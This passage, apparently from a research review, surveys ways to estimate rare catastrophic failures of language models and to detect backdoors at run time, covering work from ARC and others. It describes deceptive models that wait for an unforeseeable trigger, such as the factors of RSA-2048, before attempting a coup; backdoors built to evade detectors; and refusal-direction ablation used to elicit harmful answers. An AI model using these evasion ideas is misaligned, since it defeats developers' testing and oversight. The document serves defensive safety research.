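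With a real model, nobody knows in advance which inputs to favour. Wu and Hilton find them with gradients, which show how much each possible change to the input would raise the model's score for the target output. One method adjusts each position in the input separately, making a token more likely if it tends to raise that score. This works badly if the failure depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. The other method takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs with a high score. It can find combinations but takes many steps.

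The random walk is an adaptation of a known technique for writing jailbreaks. Testers could convert almost any red-team search in the same way, provided they can calculate how likely the search was to produce each input. The drawback is that the estimate is zero if the search never finds a failing input.

### Reading the tail from the activations

ARC wants estimates that don't depend on finding a failure. Wu and Hilton give an example where this is clearly possible. In it, a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. But the outputs behave like random bits, so a good estimate of the probability of any one of them is 2<sup>−256</sup>.

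The Alignment Research Center describes a similar calculation for a catastrophe detector. Suppose the detector flags an action only if 20 internal quantities are all too large, and someone finds the features of the model that make each one large. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>. The result depends heavily on independence, because the true probability could be as high as 1% if the same rare condition activates all 20 features.

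The simplest general method passes a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, through the network one layer at a time:

1. Describe the inputs by the average of each number and the covariance of each pair.
2. Calculate what the averages and covariances will be after the next layer.
3. Replace the true distribution after that layer with the Gaussian that has those averages and covariances.
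4. Repeat to the end of the network, treating the catastrophe detector as its last layers, and read off the probability that the detector returns 1.

Step 3 can make the estimate very inaccurate, because a Gaussian can have the right average and standard deviation but the wrong tail. Suppose an activation follows a standard Gaussian, the next layer changes negative values to zero, and the model fails if the result is above 4. The true failure probability is about 1 in 32,000. After the layer, the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.58. A Gaussian with those values gives a failure probability of about 1 in 2.9 billion, which is about 90,000 times too low.

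ARC considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for a different reason, which is that it discards information about how the network computed each activation. In ARC's example, a complicated function h gives 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no pattern that the estimator can detect. The network's first layer takes x and outputs both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 1. But after the first layer, the estimator retains only that one number is x and the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It therefore treats the second layer's h(x) as independent of the first layer's, and estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.5.

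A better estimator would model all the layers together and treat h(x) as a single coin flip, because both layers do the same calculation. But if the modelled distribution includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, the estimator will give some probability to a network failing its own consistency checks, even if the network never fails them. If the distribution includes only combinations that some input produces, it is in effect a distribution over real inputs, and the estimate can be above zero only if one of those inputs causes a failure.

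ARC uses an example to show why restricting an estimator to real inputs is too strict. A function with N possible inputs has a 50% chance of being 0 everywhere and a 50% chance of being 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it is 1 is 1/(2N), but the restricted estimator would generally have to output zero. ARC therefore suggests tracking summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any actual distribution has them. Parulekar and Liu note that a method using such quantities has since beaten sampling on networks with random weights, though not on trained ones.

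ARC also considered describing activations as sums of independent features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. An ordinary autoencoder learns from samples, so it may never learn the features that matter in a catastrophe if none of the samples is catastrophic. ARC's version learns from a calculated distribution that includes rare inputs, but its training mostly rewards describing typical inputs accurately, so it could still leave out a "lethality" feature that is almost never active. ARC hasn't found a training objective that solves this.

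### From n samples to n² pairs

Quadratic logit decomposition is the activation method that Wu and Hilton tested most seriously. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the final step, which converts them into logits (the scores for each possible next token). It then splits each set of activations into two parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b. This avoids passing a distribution through the layers.

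Suppose the model outputs the target token whenever a + b is above 6, and three inputs give these values:

| Input | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

None of the three inputs produces the target, but one of the nine possible pairs does, because the a from input 1 and the b from input 3 add up to 7. The estimate is therefore 1/9. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion pairs, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. Sorting the values makes it possible to count the successful pairs without checking each one.

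In the real method, a is the part of the activations along one chosen direction, and b is everything else. The method uses the direction in which the smallest change from the average makes the model output the target, after adjusting for how the activations normally vary.

The method saves the most samples when the two parts, a and b, contribute equally to the output. If both follow bell curves, an event with a probability of one in a billion then needs only about 32,000 samples, or about 100,000 if b matters twice as much as a. If the output depends on only one part, recombining doesn't help, and the tester needs a billion samples.

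It also assumes that a and b are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. In the table above, inputs with a high a might never have a high b, in which case the successful pair could never occur. Wu and Hilton found that with many more samples, the estimates improved and then levelled off, but were still worse than those from importance sampling. This is good evidence that the independence assumption is the main source of error, since an uneven split would matter less as the sample grew.

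### Single-token events in small models

Most later work starts from a 2024 experiment on small language models, in which Wu and Hilton asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The model always picked its top choice, so only the input was random.

The researchers built eight input distributions, each of which picks tokens independently. One consists of random English words, another uses random Spanish tokens, and a third fills in the blanks in a pattern like "A for _ R for _ C for _". For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then usually chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimators were limited to about 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

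The table converts their squared errors on a logarithmic scale into error factors. A value of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap between logits | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
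| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would estimate zero for nearly every token and so couldn't tell them apart. Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition and then the constant guess. The method that adjusts each position separately worked less well as the models got larger, probably because combinations of tokens mattered more. The random-walk method did better on the larger models, although its accuracy varied a lot between distributions. On the four-layer model, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.7 for the fill-in pattern and more than 10 for random fragments of Python names.

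The comparison favoured importance sampling in one respect, because it needed a separate set of runs for each of the 256 target tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition used the same 65,536 runs for all of them. Importance sampling also needed gradients, which required extra computation.

All these figures are also better than a tester could expect in practice, because Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities. A developer who doesn't know those probabilities can't do the same. For each token they scored, Wu and Hilton fitted a correction curve to the other tokens. One purpose of the correction was to replace estimates of zero, for which their main error measure is undefined.

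### Scoring an estimate of zero

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu used the same models, distributions and range of probabilities, but scored the raw estimates, without the correction. Importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and a developer might easily mistake a zero for evidence that a failure won't happen.

Wu and Hilton's main measure of error, for a true probability p and an estimate p̂, was

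$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, while one ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite score. Parulekar and Liu replace this with

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small number ε keeps the score finite when p̂ is zero. The setting α controls whether the score penalizes overestimates or underestimates more. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is too high gets almost the same penalty as one that is too low by the same factor, and larger values of α penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's measure.

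They also introduced an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to activations. It starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, and copies them to refill the population. It then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes them further from the target than the current cutoff. If it keeps one in ten each round and reaches the target after nine rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1<sup>9</sup>, or one in a billion.

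The random moves require a description of which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu use a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve. When they tuned the method, bell curves typically led to errors about five times as large by their measure, which suggests that bell curves describe the extremes poorly even in these small models.

With α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score heavily penalized low estimates, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. The ranking therefore depends partly on how serious each kind of error is. For a catastrophe, a developer would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, although its estimates aren't guaranteed upper limits. Wu and Hilton's finding that importance sampling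 performs best seems to depend on correcting the zeros.

The activations that splitting reaches might not correspond to any real text. On one distribution, splitting sometimes gave estimates that were far too low because its description of plausible activations was wrong. For both activation methods, errors varied much more from token to token than from run to run, so getting the same estimate twice is little evidence that it is accurate.

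The "true" probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. This error is small compared with those of the estimators, but it makes comparisons less reliable on the rarest tokens, where splitting had most of its advantage.

### When the chance is in the answer

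The experiments above varied only the input. Angell and colleagues instead keep the request fixed and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled answer will be harmful. The five models in their April 2026 study have between 1 billion and 14 billion weights.

Their version of importance sampling uses the model's internals to create an unsafe copy. They compare average activations on harmful and harmless examples to find a direction associated with refusing requests, then use it to make the copy less likely to refuse. They sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it.

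The weights are hard to control because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model makes every token in a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the altered model with the original. They can also switch back to the original after the opening tokens, so that every later token has a ratio of 1. An automatic procedure uses a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model and when to switch.

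The estimates mostly matched the results of sampling 10,000 answers per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, in tests on two of the models with 20 leading questions for each.

These checks can't confirm much smaller estimates. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 answers, and the comparison left out requests where the event never appeared. This matters for the study's most striking result, that rewording a request can change its risk enormously. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

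The high figures are fairly credible, because ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers at about the predicted rates. The figure of 5 in a trillion is much less certain. The altered model may have missed some of the ways Phi-4 could give a harmful answer, just as the loaded process missed 333333, and checking the figure would take trillions of samples, which is too many to run.

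Developers also want to know about the risk from untested requests. If the estimated risk is at most τ for a share F of requests, the probability that at least one of n new requests has an estimated risk above τ is 1 − F<sup>n</sup>. Jones and colleagues had already made similar forecasts. Angell and colleagues explain that sampling took too much computation, so the earlier forecasts used the probability of one handwritten harmful answer to each request. The new estimates include every harmful answer the judge can recognise.

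Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. The risks of a random 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst risks in the other 70% well. This is an easier test than deployment, because nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups. Predicting the risk of new kinds of request would be harder.

### Rarer events and longer searches

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events and could check their estimates. They also kept the input fixed, so that the randomness came from sampling the continuation, but they changed the model's weights rather than its activations. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, samples from the copy, and reweights the results.

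The copy has to be trained on a substitute goal that gives feedback on every sample, because at first it almost never produces the event itself. If the event is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the goal could be to issue a delete command. Many attempts would fail for lack of permission, which wastes some samples but doesn't bias the estimate. A goal that leaves out some of the ways the event can happen is much worse, because the copy may then rarely produce them.

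Yang and colleagues show what determines the error. If the copy produces the event with probability r, the variance of an estimate from N samples, relative to the square of the true probability, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here χ² measures how far the copy distorts the relative frequencies of the different ways the event can happen. In the example with only 777777, there is only one way, so χ² is 0, r is 1/64, and 1,000 samples give the standard error of 25%. Training the copy harder increases r but can also increase χ². The method therefore penalises the copy for moving too far from the original model, and adjusts the penalty according to how unequal the sampled weights are. If the event can happen in a way that the copy never produces, the sampled weights can't show it.

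The tests covered more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They used two models, GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million weights, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion weights. For events that depend on particular tokens appearing in the output and have probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy.

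Individual estimates are still imprecise despite this efficiency. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates fell within 1.2 powers of ten of the true probability on average, a factor of about 16. If the true probability is one in 100 million, an estimate could easily be anywhere from about one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. That is probably good enough to separate a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to decide whether a risk is just above or below a limit. A larger sample would narrow the range, provided the copy produces the event in all the important ways it can happen.

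In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues also start from a fixed prompt, so the randomness is in the continuation, but they sample every token from the original model instead of building an unsafe copy. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and devote more computation to the answers that seem most likely to end badly.

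Suppose there are eight partial answers, each with a weight of 1/8, and one looks more dangerous than the rest. The method puts that answer in one group and the other seven in another, then gives each group four places. The dangerous answer becomes four copies with a weight of 1/32 each, and four answers drawn from the other seven get a weight of 7/32 each. If one of the dangerous copies becomes a harmful answer and none of the other seven partial answers does, the estimate is 1/32. The method can reach much rarer outcomes by repeating these steps several times during an answer.

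The groups can be based on the model's internal activations, which can contain early signs of how an answer will end. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it less precise because the extra copies go to answers that are no more likely than others to end badly. They report that the method is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on several safety-related tasks, including one about toxic stories, with both small and large language models.

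Another advantage is that developers can change their definition of harm later and reuse the same answers. However, an unsafe copy trained to produce one kind of harm might rarely produce another, so those answers could give a badly wrong estimate under the new definition.

### Probabilities that are still missing

None of these studies estimates the failure probability of a system like ARC's engineering assistant, which would receive inputs from a realistic distribution and produce long, complicated outputs for a detector to judge. The studies by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu let the input vary, but their inputs are strings of independent tokens, and they estimate the probability of a single output token. The other experiments have longer outputs but estimate the risk for one request at a time.

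Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of estimate. The simplest way is to sample many requests, estimate the risk of each, and average the results, but this still misses rare dangerous requests. If one request in a million always leads to a catastrophe, a sample of 7,725 requests will almost certainly not include it, however accurate each estimate is. To find such requests, the tester would need to search over requests and answers together. The chosen distribution may also leave out some dangerous inputs, and no estimate based on it can account for them.

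Angell and colleagues also didn't test multi-turn conversations or models that reason at length before answering. They give formulas for both, but a conversation requires a simulated user, and errors in the simulation would affect the result. Yang and colleagues wrote their method with autonomous agents in mind, but the events they could verify were in text from fairly small models. Most of these methods also need access to the model's weights or activations, which outside testers often don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models that testers can only query.

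Checking the answers will become harder as the events become more realistic. To see a one-in-a-billion harmful answer about four times, as in Wu and Hilton's reference data, a tester would need to generate and judge about 4 billion complete answers to a single request. The judge's errors would also matter far more than they do with 10,000 answers, because wrongly flagging one harmless answer in 10 million would produce about 400 false alarms, a hundred times the number of real cases.

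These benchmarks don't test for deceptive alignment either. Wu and Hilton propose looking for it with an input distribution broad enough to include any situation that might arise in deployment, but their experiment, like Parulekar and Liu's, used ordinary small models. Neither experiment shows whether an estimator could detect a dangerous behaviour that stays completely inactive on every input the estimator samples.

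## Is a dangerous input easier to recognise than to foresee?

A behaviour that never appears in an estimator's samples may be much easier to notice once the input that triggers it has arrived. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in the engineering assistant. A run-time detector is given the assistant and one project description, and has to decide whether that description contains the trigger, whereas someone inspecting the assistant without an input has to decide whether any trigger exists.

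In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano expects run-time detection to be "radically easier" than inspecting a model in advance, because the detector already has the input. It can run the model and examine how it produces that output. An inspector has to work out from the weights whether any of an astronomical number of inputs would make the model misbehave. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition for researchers, face a task of this kind, in which they receive a model and must say whether it has a backdoor or produce an input that triggers it. Christiano thinks this is likely to be very difficult.

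Cryptography gives this view some support. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues, who tampered with the training of a simple type of model so that anyone with a secret key can change its answer by slightly altering the input. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights. But the same researchers found a run-time defence, which averages the model's answers over many small random changes to the input. The defence requires the model to satisfy a smoothness condition, so it doesn't show that run-time detection is easy in general.

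### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. *Low Probability Estimation* describes Christiano's example of an AI system that behaves well until it sees those primes, then attempts a coup. The system can check proposed factors by multiplying them, so it will recognise the right ones when somebody finds them.

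No distribution that a red team can build today would help much. Even if the team suspected this trigger and filled its prompts with random primes of the right length, each prompt would have less than a one in 10<sup>300</sup> chance of containing a factor. A perfect estimator would therefore give a failure probability of practically zero. The model that waits for 2032 is an easier case, because many documents might serve as evidence that the year has come. *Low Probability Estimation* adds that training the system to reduce such a tiny estimate would probably leave its plan unchanged, since the training signal would be too weak to stand out from the noise.

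The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that a deceptive system could wait for the solution to any cryptographic puzzle, or for an event that it can predict and the red team can't. ARC hopes to include in the estimate whatever the system knows about the inputs it will receive. But getting that knowledge out of an uncooperative model looks like the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the former ARC researcher knows of no proposed solution.

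A run-time detector receives the factors when the system does. If the system multiplies them and compares the product with RSA-2048, the comparison succeeds for the first time, which should raise an alarm, as the date check does in Xu's day-50 example. The detector therefore has the information it needs, though it may not always be able to use it.

Inspection at rest might also work here. An inspector who found the comparison in the weights could recognise the danger without knowing the factors, since everyone knows that the factors exist. The inspector could also edit the model so that the comparison always succeeds, then watch how the model behaves. This edit might make a harmless model look dangerous, for example by switching on a part that predicts how a hostile AI would act. Neither method works if the model does the comparison in a form that nobody can recognise.

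### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalises run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a class F of functions, such as all circuits up to a certain size, that take an n-bit string and return 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
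2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The backdoored function must give a different answer on the trigger while almost always agreeing with the original:

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

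Here ε is the largest share of inputs that the backdoor may affect. The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, and also wins if f* breaks these rules. The defender can read the whole function it receives and run it on samples from D, but never sees the other function. Guessing wins half the time, and F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

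This attacker is stronger than those in most backdoor benchmarks because it can design the backdoor around the detector. Unlike a real attacker, though, it can't choose the trigger. The game has to forbid this because the attacker could otherwise take any two functions that disagree on a single input and make that input the trigger, and there would be no way to tell which function was the original.

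The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger, x*. Suppose that each function in F returns 1 on exactly one of a million equally likely inputs and 0 on the rest. If the attacker could see x* first, it could choose an f that returns 1 on x* and an f* that returns 1 on another input. The attack would then remove an unusual output on x* instead of adding one. With or without an attack, the defender would nearly always receive a function and an input on which it returns 0, so it could only guess whether there had been an attack.

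Under the actual rules, f is chosen before the random trigger x*, so f almost certainly returns 0 on x*. The attacker must then choose the f* that returns 1 on x*. The defender wins nearly every time by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

### Relearning the function

For other classes, the defender can try to work out what the original function would have answered by learning it again:

1. Draw random inputs from D and label them with the received function's answers.
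2. Learn a new function from these examples.
3. Check whether the new function agrees with the received one on the input in question.
4. Repeat with new samples, and reject if more than half of the new functions disagree.

This works because f and f* agree on nearly all of D. If a sample contains no input on which they differ, its labels are exactly those f would have given, and the learner ends up with something close to f. The learner is probably right about the trigger too, because the trigger is another random draw from D. Christiano and colleagues put about 1/(5ε) examples in each sample, so at most one sample in five contains a disagreement, which is too few to decide the vote.

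The number of examples a learner needs depends on the VC dimension, d, of the class F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. With unlimited computing time, a defender who uses relearning wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these figures are above one half. If d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time, and no method can guarantee more than about 99.995%.

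Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find in ordinary testing. The defender wants to avoid the affected inputs while relearning the function. When those inputs are rarer (a smaller ε), the defender can use larger samples and learn the function more accurately.

The learner behind this guarantee takes exponential time, but any fast learner can replace it if the class is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, with high probability and to any desired accuracy. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. For 99% confidence, the proof uses 922 relearned functions. Fewer would probably be enough in practice, but relearning even a few would take a lot of compute with a large language model.

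Christiano and colleagues also give a method that needs only one new function. The defender draws it at random, favouring functions that agree with the received one on most inputs, and rejects an input if the two functions give different answers. The guarantee is only slightly weaker. For a neural network, they suggest approximating this by randomly changing the weights. Functional attribution is similar, but it compares how losses change instead of checking whether the answer changes.

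### Deep leaves and scrambled circuits

Relearning does not use information about how the received function computes its answer. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a method that uses this information and takes no longer than running the tree once.

A decision tree checks input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k, reached after checking k different bits, receives a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of them. Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and at depth k* in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, and these make up at least 2<sup>−(k + k*)</sup> of all inputs. The trees can disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so for a rare backdoor at least one of the two leaves must be deep. A random input seldom reaches a deep leaf in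 the original tree, because that tree has a limited number of leaves. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can reject any input that reaches a deep leaf there.

For decision trees with up to 1,000 leaves, rejecting every input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more wins at least 99% of the time against any backdoor that affects fewer than one input in 10 billion. The proof assumes that inputs are uniformly random. Of the paper's methods, this is the closest to mechanistic anomaly detection as ARC imagined it, because it flags an input based on the path that led to the answer.

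The idea is harder to extend than it seems. Thomas Read, who worked with ARC, found a backdoored formula that passes the obvious test, which is to check each logic gate for an unusual combination of inputs. The original formula returns 1 if the last two bits are both 1. With 30 bits, the backdoored version is wrong on only about one input in a billion, yet every combination of inputs to each gate occurs at least an eighth of the time. An equivalent form of the backdoored formula has a suspicious part that is active on only two inputs, including the trigger. A detector that examines a network's components separately could miss a backdoor in the same way.

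No fast method can do noticeably better than guessing on the class of polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that "indistinguishability obfuscation" is possible, meaning that a program can scramble a circuit so well that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it started from.

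The attacker's original function is a scrambled circuit that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. Once the trigger x* is known, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which computes the right bit for every other input but reveals nothing about the bit for x*. The backdoored function uses the punctured key and stores the wrong bit for x*. Without the full key, the correct bit looks like a coin flip, so the defender can't tell that the stored one is wrong. The scrambling also hides that the function contains a stored bit.

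So a defender who is given the trigger can't always recognise it, even when the backdoor affects a single input. The obstacle is computing time, since a defender with unlimited time could win by relearning. A defender with the full key could also win easily by computing the right bit and comparing. It is still unknown whether fast defence is possible for circuits with only a few layers of gates.

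### From the game to trained networks

To apply the game to deceptive alignment, let f be an honest model, f* a deceptive one, D the training distribution and x* an input on which the deceptive model turns against its developers. ARC argues that ε would be small. A network's VC dimension, d, is roughly its number of weights, and developers tend to use more training examples for larger networks. If the two models disagreed on much more than a fraction 1/d of inputs, the bad behaviour would often show up during training, which would remove it.

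This is a reasonable argument for an ε of around 1/d or less, but the guarantee is useful only when ε is much smaller. If a network with 8 billion weights has a VC dimension of 8 billion, 1 − 15dε is better than guessing only when ε is below about one in 240 billion. Such bounds are usually far too pessimistic about real networks, so relearning might work for much more common backdoors, though experiments would have to show that because the theorem doesn't.

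The assumption that the trigger is random is a more serious problem. A deceptive model chooses when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so a relearned model that is right on nearly all of D could still be wrong on the input where that happens. Relearning also repeats the kind of training that produced the deceptive model. If the new models are deceptive as well, they may all misbehave on the same input, and the vote will accept that input. ARC suspects that relearning works only because of this flaw in the analogy. It is more hopeful about a detector that could spot how a model concludes that training is over, but the depth test for decision trees is one of very few examples of a defence that uses the model's internal mechanism.

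The negative result doesn't carry over directly either. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographically scrambled circuit, although trained networks are hard enough to read that a milder version of the problem could arise. Developers also have a record of how the model came about, which the defender in the game lacks. ARC hopes this record could serve the same purpose as the secret key, and proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations.

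A later result shows that the attacker's abilities matter. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. If those examples teach the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get a trigger detector. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. Scrambling therefore gives this attacker no advantage.

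Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. When the trigger was a high value in one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models did no better than chance on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

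This is much less useful against rare catastrophes, where the aim is to catch the first one, because the defender needs labelled triggers. Kaneko shows that a defender can sometimes generate them by searching the model for phrases that set off the backdoor. The search worked well for simple triggers, but when the trigger combined ten phrases, 10,000 examples were not enough in most runs. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 when they built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

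It also does not cover deceptive alignment, because Kaneko assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. A deceptive model's trigger may never have appeared in training. If the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048, for example, no one could have included it in the training data, so a defender would have no labelled examples from which to relearn the rule.

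## Do both approaches need the same missing account of how networks work?

ARC hoped that one mechanistic explanation of a network could serve both tasks. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who wrote *Low Probability Estimation*, explains in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC also chose the two tasks to make its goal more concrete. It is hard to judge whether an explanation of a network is good enough, but easier to check whether it produces a good estimate or exposes an anomaly.

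### Two features and a demolition

Suppose someone studies the engineering assistant's weights and finds that it recommends demolishing a building when two internal features are both active. Feature A is active when the building is close to collapse, and feature B is active when nobody can repair it. Each is active on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If they are independent, both are active on 1 in 1,000,000 inputs, which is the estimated probability of the recommendation.

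In 100,000 runs, each feature will be active about 100 times, which is enough to estimate the product to within about 14%. Counting demolition recommendations directly would take about 50 million runs to reach the same precision.

A detector can use the same explanation to find anomalies. When the assistant recommends a demolition, the detector checks whether A and B are both active. It flags the input if either is inactive, because the explanation then doesn't account for the recommendation. A trusted set of 5,000 past projects would probably contain about five with A and five with B, but none with both, so a detector that only compares activations might flag the first honest demolition. The detector that uses the explanation doesn't flag it, because its rule comes from the weights rather than from the trusted set.

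However, estimation needs an explanation that includes rare causes, while detection mostly needs the common ones. Suppose a planted trigger also makes the assistant recommend demolition on one input in 100 million. Leaving the trigger out of the explanation lowers the estimate by only 1% and lets the detector flag the trigger when it appears. But if the trigger is the only way to get some other, forbidden output, leaving it out lowers the estimate for that output to zero. If the explanation does include the trigger, something like Christiano's ε test has to remove it for detection to work.

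### What could count as an explanation

ARC doesn't expect to prove how networks behave, so it is looking for a weaker kind of explanation. Its main candidate starts from the presumption of independence, which means making an estimate as if quantities were unrelated, then revising it when someone finds a reason they are related.

In a personal account published by ARC, one of its researchers illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers are similar. Under the presumption of independence, each unchecked number is equally likely to score +1 or −1, whatever the checked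 scores were, so the estimate is 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or practically zero. If the presumption is right, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, and the sampling estimate is far too high.

Nobody has proved that the scores behave as if they were independent. ARC claims that if they don't, there is a reason, and that someone who finds it can add it to the argument.

Covariance propagation, the layer-by-layer Gaussian method, applies this idea to networks. As an explanation, it records which earlier quantities make later ones vary together. Suppose the assistant has an earlier feature for severe corrosion, active on 1 in 2,000 inputs, which switches on both A and B. Each of them also comes on for unrelated reasons on another 1 in 2,000 inputs. For features that are either on or off,

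$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

The first term is still about one in a million, but the covariance due to corrosion is about one in 2,000, so the estimate is now 500 times higher.

Adding detail to the explanation improves the estimate, but it also gives the detector more ways to flag honest recommendations. About 1 in 2,000 demolition recommendations will come from A and B without corrosion. These recommendations are honest, but a detector that checks for corrosion will flag them, and so will the ε test if ε is above 0.05%.

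The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also considered causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. A researcher states which parts of the network matter for some behaviour, then replaces the activations of the other parts with ones from different inputs. If the demolition recommendation depends only on A and B, it should stay the same after any replacement that leaves A and B unchanged. Researchers can already run this test on trained networks. But it checks an explanation only on the inputs they try, so it would almost certainly miss a trigger that appears once in 100 million inputs. Christiano expected causal scrubbing and ARC's own approach to face similar difficulties.

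### Regularities in the world

Buildings close to collapse are often beyond repair, but if the assistant computes A and B separately, nobody can learn this from its weights. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and considers them a major unsolved problem for ARC.

*Low Probability Estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three will coincide in 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, they will coincide in 1 in 5,000, which is 25 million times as often. We can't tell from the model's weights which case is closer to the truth.

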